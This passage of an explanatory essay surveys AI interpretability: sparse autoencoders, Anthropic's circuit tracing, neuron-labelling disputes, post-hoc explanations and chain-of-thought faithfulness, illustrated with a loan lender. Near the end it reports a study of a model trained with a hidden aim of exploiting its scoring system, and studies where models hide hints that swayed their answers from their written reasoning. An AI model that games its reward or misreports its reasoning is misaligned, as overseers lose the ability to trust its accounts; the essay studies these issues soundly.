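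Large networks are harder to understand because a neuron (another name for a unit) often responds to several things. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, argued that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in the weights by studying the connections between neurons. But it also described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars, which became a standard example of a single neuron responding to unrelated concepts.

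In 2023 researchers at Anthropic looked for patterns across many neurons instead. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity at any given time as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. As they reported in *Towards monosemanticity*, they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such patterns, or features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

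A year later they found millions of features in Claude Sonnet, a commercial language model, and tested some of them by changing their strength. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* describes a feature for unsafe code. When the researchers strengthened it, Claude wrote code with a bug that an attacker could exploit. When they suppressed it, Claude wrote harmless code. This test is better evidence than a label alone, because the feature could have responded to unsafe code without affecting what Claude wrote.

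### One rhyme, step by step

In 2025 the same company traced how features combine while Claude writes. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Claude answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the researchers had expected Claude to choose its words one at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end.

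"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers replaced parts of the model with an easier-to-read substitute built from features, then traced which features influenced which others. Before Claude had written any of the second line, features for words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active, including one for "rabbit". These features then influenced the earlier words of the second line, so that they led up to the rhyme.

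To test this account, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break. Claude wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. These endings would have been hard to predict from the idea that Claude looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

The researchers said their method gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a fraction of the computation. It did not explain what determined which earlier words the model drew on at each step, and it left some internal activity unassigned to any feature. The published examples are successes, so they can't show how Claude handles the other three-quarters of prompts.

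It also took a person a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. If each new word of a reply took three hours, a reply of 1,000 words would take 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Much of the work on one word would carry over to the next, and AI tools can now do some of it. But a person would still have to connect more than a thousand partial accounts to explain why the whole reply reached its conclusion.

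### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Another Anthropic team looked for the concepts that a model could talk about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's findings to a theory that a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic.

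The Jacobian lens is a tool that measures how a small change in a model's internal pattern affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that this identifies concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". The tool's developers call the set of such patterns the J-space.

Anthropic reports, in a summary reposted as *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, that Claude can use these concepts in many ways. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

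The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss what the results mean for theories of consciousness. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences. The limits of the J-space matter more to someone trying to follow Claude's reasoning. The J-space plays no part in most of what Claude does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. If the lender used such a model to judge applications, an auditor might see that "illness" was active before a refusal but miss an automatic tendency to mark down people who write in a certain style.

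### Were the neurons readable all along?

Cammarata now thinks that he and his colleagues misread the neurons. On 15 October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, through his employer, the interpretability company Goodfire. He had gone back to the neuron for cats and cars and found that the images share a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activity the other way.

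He calls the usual cause "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect one thing and then also learns to detect related things. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron mixed unrelated concepts.

In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another of Cammarata's examples. A neuron in an advanced language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing apparently random characters. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words.

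His main figures come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Each neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, so that remainder is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, but has promised the details in a later technical paper.

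Cammarata also argues that each neuron researchers understand makes others easier to understand, because it limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword. He adds that larger models have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. It may therefore be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out a vague concept such as deception. He suggests that reading a network's own neurons might be most of what researchers need, but calls this idea "highly speculative".

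Cammarata's critics mostly accept that his work is interesting. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of the example neurons still mix concepts. "V shape" fits the neuron for cats and cars, but a person who looks hard enough can find something in common between almost any two things. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

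The improvement over earlier work is also hard to measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023, at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. But the 2023 project used a different standard. It scored each explanation by whether another AI model could use it to predict when the neuron would fire, and a neuron with one main meaning can still fire at other times. Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is a real advance, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

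Even perfect labels would not show how the neurons work together. In an example from Nanda, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The risk of error also grows with the number of labels. If each label has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that every label in a 10-neuron circuit is right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Cammarata's crossword argument is a partial answer, since a wrong label should clash with its neighbours, but he would have to show that this happens often enough for researchers to catch the mistake.

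### Two true descriptions of the same activity

Cammarata's rivals have had their own trouble with sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the optimism of 2023 had faded by 2024–2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. When researchers tried using features for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well.

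The earlier network with two units for redundancy, illness and divorce shows how two maps can differ without either being wrong. An application that mentions redundancy and illness sets the units to 0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder with a list of three patterns, one for each event, describes this as the redundancy pattern plus the illness pattern. Another autoencoder, with room for a fourth pattern, might add one for 0.5 and 0.87 and label it "lost job through illness". Both reproduce the activity exactly:

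| Patterns on the list | Description of the activity | Error | Patterns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy, illness, divorce | Redundancy + illness | 0 | 2 |
| The same three, plus "lost job through illness" | "Lost job through illness" | 0 | 1 |

Training favours the second description because it uses fewer patterns, but that doesn't show that the network treats losing a job through illness as one thing. An engineer could try to test which description is right by removing a pattern. Removing the redundancy pattern leaves the units at −0.5 and 0.87, which is the illness pattern, while removing the combined pattern takes them to zero. The two descriptions therefore lead to different predictions about what the network will do next, but they can still be hard to tell apart if later layers react in the same way to both changes.

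*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations of a model should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current ones fall short. Its evidence comes from other people's results rather than a new experiment. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, and the same change can work on one input but not on a similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which one really does.

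A translation model could be trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that helps it choose the masculine form in Spanish could then be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and no example from that text can show which. The model is biased only if it uses the profession to guess the gender. To find out, researchers would have to try sentences unlike the training text, such as one about a female doctor.

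Real features also fail in this way. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers identified a feature for refusing requests from a model's activity during chats, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Researchers can also test sparse autoencoders on untrained networks, whose weights are random. Common summary scores often cannot show whether a sparse autoencoder has found something the network learned or a pattern that would be there without training.

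Some interventions do work. Lee and colleagues describe a system that reads knee X-rays by first estimating concepts chosen by medical experts. When experts corrected those concepts, its predictions improved considerably. In another project, researchers boosted a language model's features for regular expressions, a notation for searching text, and the model got better at tasks that required them. But experts would have to choose new concepts to adapt the X-ray system to a different task.

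Sparse autoencoders have also done worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a set of tests for finding and controlling concepts in language models. Stanford researcher Christopher Potts mentions this result in *Methodological disaster zone*, and the broader complaint that advanced methods are often no better than simple data analysis. If a plain statistical test finds biased refusals as reliably as a circuit diagram does, the lender's auditor has little reason to pay for the diagram. The diagram could still be correct, though, and she might need it to explain how the bias arises.

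*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey, lists incompleteness and poor scaling among the field's open problems and warns that a partial account can give people false confidence. An engineer who has traced one circuit for late payments may assume she knows how the network treats all late payments, when other circuits handle the cases she didn't examine.

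### A permanent limit or an early stage?

Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* reports that in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, doubted, for fundamental reasons, that anyone would ever fully interpret what happens inside a network, though he expected some interesting clues. He hoped instead that people could break down how an AI reaches its answers into steps they could interpret. Two years later he was a senior adviser on the survey by Barez and colleagues, which is consistent with his doubts because a method can catch some dangerous behaviour without explaining the whole model.

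In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball recalls that Olah has raised the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter". Ball once wrote that people might never be able to explain networks in a way that satisfies human reason. He has become more hopeful since Cammarata's essay, though he says Cammarata may be wrong. He compares networks to steam engines, which people built and used long before thermodynamics could explain them.

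Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make the most detailed case that this is an early stage. They point out that few sciences have such good data. Physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observations, but deep learning researchers already have the exact equations that govern a network's training and can record every weight at every step. They see the main obstacle as "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". By opacity they mean hidden information, so they don't disagree with writers who call a network opaque because it is too complex to follow.

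They expect a theory of averages and trends, like the physics of gases, and leave the study of particular mechanisms to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. They already have some simple laws. For example, a network's error often falls in a regular way as developers add training data. If the lender finds that its network's error rate, now 20%, falls by a tenth each time it doubles the data, the lender can predict that three more doublings will bring the rate down to 20% × 0.9³, or about 14.6%.

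A mature science of networks might resemble weather forecasting, with good general laws and useful short-range predictions but no explanation of each gust. That would be real knowledge, of the coarse kind that Stein and Raidl thought possible, but it wouldn't tell an applicant how the network had used her late payments. Her complaint about opaque reasoning would remain, even if the optimists could say that their science had succeeded.

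### Predictions that would count

Researchers could show convincingly that they understand a network by using its internals to predict something that nobody could predict as well from its past behaviour. Suppose one team gets the weights of the lender's network and another gets only a long list of its decisions. The team without the weights trains an imitation of the network. Before anyone runs the network on 1,000 new applications, the team with the weights names 30 on which it expects the imitation to disagree with the network. The two then turn out to agree on 970. If the team had chosen its 30 at random, it would probably have got about one right. Getting 24 right would show that it knew something about how the network works.

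In a related test in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. This is evidence that access helps, but some of the successful teams' evidence came from the training data, so the result doesn't show what they could have learned from the weights alone.

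Such tests would best support the young-science view if the methods kept working on new models, on long replies and on behaviour that nobody had planted. A single success on a short prompt would not be enough, since even pessimists like Bengio expect these methods to yield some clues.

Evidence that a network will always be opaque is harder to identify, because researchers can always blame a failure on their present tools. The best evidence would be that better tools and more computing power stopped improving predictions while much of the network's behaviour remained unexplained. Another sign would be that every accurate account of a network turned out to be nearly as long as the list of its weights, because a person could not follow such an account any better than the network itself.

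People who think access is enough would need experiments showing that ordinary users who could see the full model, without special tools, made better decisions than users who couldn't. The apartment experiments found no such improvement, even with a formula that used only two facts. Supporters could repeat them with experts who had weeks to study the model.

Cammarata's claim would be easier to test than any of these. Other researchers could take his labels for a random sample of neurons, use them to predict when each neuron will fire on new text, and score the predictions as OpenAI did in 2023. They could also shuffle the labels among the neurons and score those predictions, to see how much of the original score comes from labels vague enough to fit almost anything.

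## Can a decision be explained without understanding the model?

Even if nobody ever understands the lender's network, the lender still has to give a refused applicant some explanation. It could run a second, simpler program that measures how the network's outputs vary with its inputs and reports which facts seem to have affected the decision. Such a report is called a post-hoc explanation, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches what actually produced the output. Some writers think such explanations do more harm than good, while others think even an unfaithful one can be useful.

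### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand, instead of opaque models with added explanations.

Suppose the lender explains its network with a three-line rule that imitates the network's decisions. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong". A rule that matched the network on every applicant could replace it, so if the lender still needs the network, the two must differ on some applicants, and those applicants get a false explanation.

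Even when a rule used to explain a network's decisions agrees with most of them, it may disagree with many of the refusals. Suppose the network refuses 200 of 1,000 applications, and the rule agrees with it on 900. If 60 of the 100 disagreements are about applicants the network refused, then 30% of the people refused would be given reasons from a rule that would have approved them.

An imitation can also produce the same outputs as the original model from different information. ProPublica fitted a linear model (a weighted sum) to COMPAS, the secret score for predicting reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be a weighted sum and may not use race at all. Its use of age and criminal record, which are correlated with race, could explain ProPublica's result.

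Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong holds for explanations that stand in for the whole model. But a statement about one decision, such as "With no late payments you would have scored 36," can leave out almost everything about the model and still be true. Rudin objects to the usefulness of these statements rather than their truth. She thinks they are generally not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help anyone combine the model's output with facts the model lacks.

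She also prefers simple models for practical reasons. An engineer who adds an explanation program has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of loan forms with three entries. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see this may not realise that they have to allow for it themselves.

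### Does a model that people can follow cost accuracy?

London's warning about missed diagnoses counts against Rudin's advice only if models that people can follow are less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart's axes have no units, and it is not based on data.

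Rudin's best-known counterexample is a rule that the program CORELS found in the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It makes about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained more from reading the models than from choosing between algorithms, because reading them exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

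Later evidence on tables of data mostly supports her. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of model that show each factor's effect separately, as the later pneumonia model did, with seven standard machine-learning methods. Across 20 datasets, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But that year Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A lender with a small table might therefore lose some accuracy by choosing a rule it could print, and would have to measure how much.

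With images, the answer depends on how much of the reasoning people want to follow. Rudin's group built a network that identifies birds by matching parts of a photograph, such as the head, to parts of training photographs. The group reported that it was about as accurate as similar ordinary networks. But a deep network still computes how similar two parts are, so a person can see which parts matched but not why.

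For language models, the trade-off between interpretability and performance looks real so far. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses models trained to have few connections between units, which have circuits that are easier to find but perform worse. A model of this kind that matched an ordinary one would be too large to be practical. Barbiero and colleagues reported concept-based language models that lost no performance, but designed them for a formal user with a fixed vocabulary. A lender can avoid part of the problem by using a language model only to copy figures from applicants' letters and making the decision with a short rule.

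Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a model that people can understand performs equally well. She also makes a weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how accurate the understandable alternatives are. The weaker proposal suits the mixed evidence better because it would make each organisation compare the models on its own data.

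### The defence of imperfect explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues that post-hoc explanations can help a doctor decide when to accept a model's output, even though they only approximate the model. It cites a 2024 study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays using an opaque model. Some of them also received saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The maps improved their accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Experts who had explanations were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

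Researchers found that a network for reading X-rays was relying on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and identified the type of machine used. If an explanation highlighted that word, a doctor would have reason to distrust the output, even without knowing what the network had done with the word. Rudin opposes relying on post-hoc explanations but grants that one would have revealed this problem.

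She objects that saliency maps show only which parts of an image a network uses. In her example, the map of evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how the network recognises dogs, but less serious for a radiologist who wants to know whether the network used the part of the image showing the lung.

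In some other studies, however, explanations made people more inclined to accept whatever the computer suggested, or made people and models perform worse together. In another, explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. The defenders answer that human explanations have similar faults, and they suggest safeguards such as having doctors record their own judgment before they see the model's. On this evidence, a hospital can't assume that explanations help, but it can test whether they do for a particular task.

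A footnote in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* describes a case in which an unfaithful explanation would mislead. A manager rejects an improvement to the company's systems and says there is no budget, but his actual concern is his own role. The lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but someone who found the money would be turned down again. Similarly, a loan applicant who paid off her debts could be refused again if the lender's letter gave her debts as the reason but its network's decision depended on something else.

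### Dividing a score among the facts

Feature attribution is a common kind of post-hoc explanation. To calculate each fact's share of an output, the method must compare the fact with a baseline. For the loan rule, each share is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's figure and the baseline figure.

The lender could compare the refused applicant with a typical applicant, who has 5 years in the job, no late payments and a debt ratio of 30%. It could also compare her with someone it barely approved, who has 3 years in the job, no late payments and a debt ratio of 52%.

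| | Compared with a typical applicant | Compared with a barely approved one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 45 | 30 |
| Years in the job (3) | −4 | 0 |
| Late payments (2) | −20 | −20 |
| Debt ratio (40%) | −5 | +6 |
| Her score | 16 | 16 |

Both accounts are correct and add up to 16. But her debt counts against her in one and in her favour in the other, because a ratio of 40% is worse than typical but better than that of the person who just passed. The lender could choose the baseline that suited it, and a letter telling her "your debt ratio lowered your score by 5 points" would mean little unless it also stated that baseline.

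Neural networks add another difficulty, because the effect of one fact can depend on another. The earlier unit, which computes 10 × late payments + 0.5 × debt ratio − 30 and replaces negative results with zero, gives 0 for the typical applicant and 10 for the refused one. If an engineer starts with the typical applicant's figures and changes the late payments first, its output rises to 5, and changing the debt ratio then raises it to 10, so each fact seems to have contributed 5. If she changes the debt ratio first, the output stays at 0, and the late payments then account for all 10.

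A popular method called SHAP uses the economist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. It averages each input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs, which here gives 7.5 to the late payments and 2.5 to the debt ratio. The rule is reasonable, but the network never computes either number.

Another method multiplies each fact by the unit's sensitivity to it, measured at the applicant's figures. That gives 10 × 2 = 20 for the late payments and 0.5 × 40 = 20 for the debt ratio. The two are therefore equally important by this method, whereas the late payments are three times as important as the debt by the previous one.

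### How the methods did when researchers tested them

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some methods passed the test because their maps changed, but others produced maps that looked much as they had before, although the network could no longer recognise anything. A method that passes can still misrepresent how the network uses its weights. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues found that post-hoc explanations may also fail to reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant feature if the user doesn't already suspect it.

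Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often different methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded by training models so that different methods gave more similar explanations. This would spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

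In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, a large group of methods including SHAP can do no better than guessing at some simple questions, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output. In these methods, the shares assigned to the features always add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate shares.

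Two imaginary lenders show how this can happen. At both, an applicant with a debt ratio of 40% scores 5 points lower than she would with 30%. If only her debt ratio differs from the baseline, its share of the score difference must be −5 at both. At the first lender, the score falls steadily by half a point per percentage point. At the second, it falls by 10 points between 30% and 35% and then rises by 5 between 35% and 40%, much as points for length of residence fell and rose at the real lender described earlier. If the applicant reduces her ratio to 38%, she gains 1 point at the first lender and loses 2 at the second. The share of −5 is correct at both lenders, but she cannot tell from it which lender is scoring her.

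Anyone who can query the model can settle the question by entering 38%. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach, in which a user first decides exactly what she wants to know about the model's behaviour and then tests it directly. This can work better than more elaborate methods.

### When a language model explains itself

If the lender uses a language model, the model can write its own explanation. Many language models write out steps before their answer, known as a chain of thought, and this often improves the answer. The lender's model might write that two late payments and a debt ratio of 40% are too risky, and then refuse the applicant. These steps may not show how the model reached its decision, but some research assumes that they do. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety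 argument depended on the steps being a true account of how the model worked. The same was true of 14 out of 35 papers on medical AI.

The written steps may not match the model's computation, because the model can also use information it doesn't write down. When it produces the answer, it processes both the steps and the original application. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the steps and one direct. If the applicant's postcode influences the refusal through the direct route, the steps may mention only her debts and late payments.

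Many parts of the network also work at once, while the text comes out one word at a time. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some internal features performed the calculation, while others worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

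The steps can also fail to lead to the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct figure of 13 in a later step without mentioning the correction. A reader who followed the steps as written would get a different result. In other experiments, some models did better on certain tasks when they could write filler such as dots, so extra text can help a model even when it means nothing.

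In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models leave out something that influenced them. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark about which answer an expert favoured. If a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written steps mentioned the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the rate well under 20%. Chen and colleagues said the rate was often below 20%, which is true of many of the individual tests but not of the two averages.

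Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. In 10,276 cases a model changed its answer to match the hint, and its steps acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models weren't clearly better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests possible reasons for the increase: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and he counted acknowledgments more generously. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate to 82.6%. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how researchers measure them, although there were many omissions in every version.

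Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the written steps but only 28.6% of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its steps and none of its answers. If the lender's letter contained only the final answer, the applicant would miss most of these mentions.

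Planted hints are artificial, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests that use them can exaggerate the problem. But in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful steps in responses to ordinary test questions without hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified each with different reasoning.

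### What an unfaithful chain of thought can still reveal

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that people ask too much of a model's written reasoning when they expect every influence on an answer to appear in it. METR suggests treating the reasoning as a scratchpad for work the model cannot easily do without writing it out. A scratchpad can leave things out and still contain calculations that the answer depends on. METR's experiments suggest that the written reasoning may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

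Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a model's written reasoning affected its final answer. They restarted the model many times from just before and just after each step and compared how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect, but the second led it to use the wrong sign in the position of one point and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%. The two remarks looked equally important on the page, and other language models that judged the steps from the text alone often missed the ones that mattered.

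These were small models solving mathematics problems, and the harder problems had more steps that affected the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of the steps to the difficulty of the task. If this holds more widely, people should be most suspicious of written reasons for easy decisions. A language model can probably decide to refuse a loan without relying on written steps, so the reasons it writes may have little to do with the refusal.

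*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful chains of thought and wrong answers, though models tended to be less certain of answers that depended on steps other than the ones that should have supported them.

### When an explanation has to be faithful

How faithful an explanation has to be depends on how people will use it. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that its network would have approved her if she had made no late payments. An engineer can check this without understanding the network, by removing the late payments from her application and running the network again. If the network approves her, the statement is true.

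Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check for language models in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Google's Gemma misread a short piece of code that produces random whole numbers, and wrote that they would range from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. This is good evidence that the names caused the error, though it doesn't show how they did so inside the network.

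Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI system to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Sometimes they also gave it one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools had helped in earlier experiments where researchers had trained a model to hide something, so the result doesn't show that they are useless. But running the model again was a better way to find out what would change its output.

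Faithfulness also matters little when people can check the output itself, as they can with a mathematical proof. Barez and colleagues consider a model that diagnoses a patient by copying the answer from a similar case and then gives textbook reasons. A doctor can compare those reasons with the patient's symptoms and test results. But Barez and colleagues warn that she may come to trust the model too much and miss systematic errors. Doboszewski and Elder think that astronomers who can independently check an opaque method have little need to make it explainable.

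A statement about how the model reached a decision has to be faithful to that process. Suppose the lender says that its network did not take an applicant's maternity leave into account. An engineer deletes the leave from her application, and the network still rejects it. This doesn't prove the lender right, because the leave might have counted against her even if her debts alone were enough for a refusal. A numerical score might reveal the difference, but the network could also have inferred the leave from a gap in her pay records, which the engineer left in. The engineer would have to identify and remove every such trace, or else find out what the network had done with the application.
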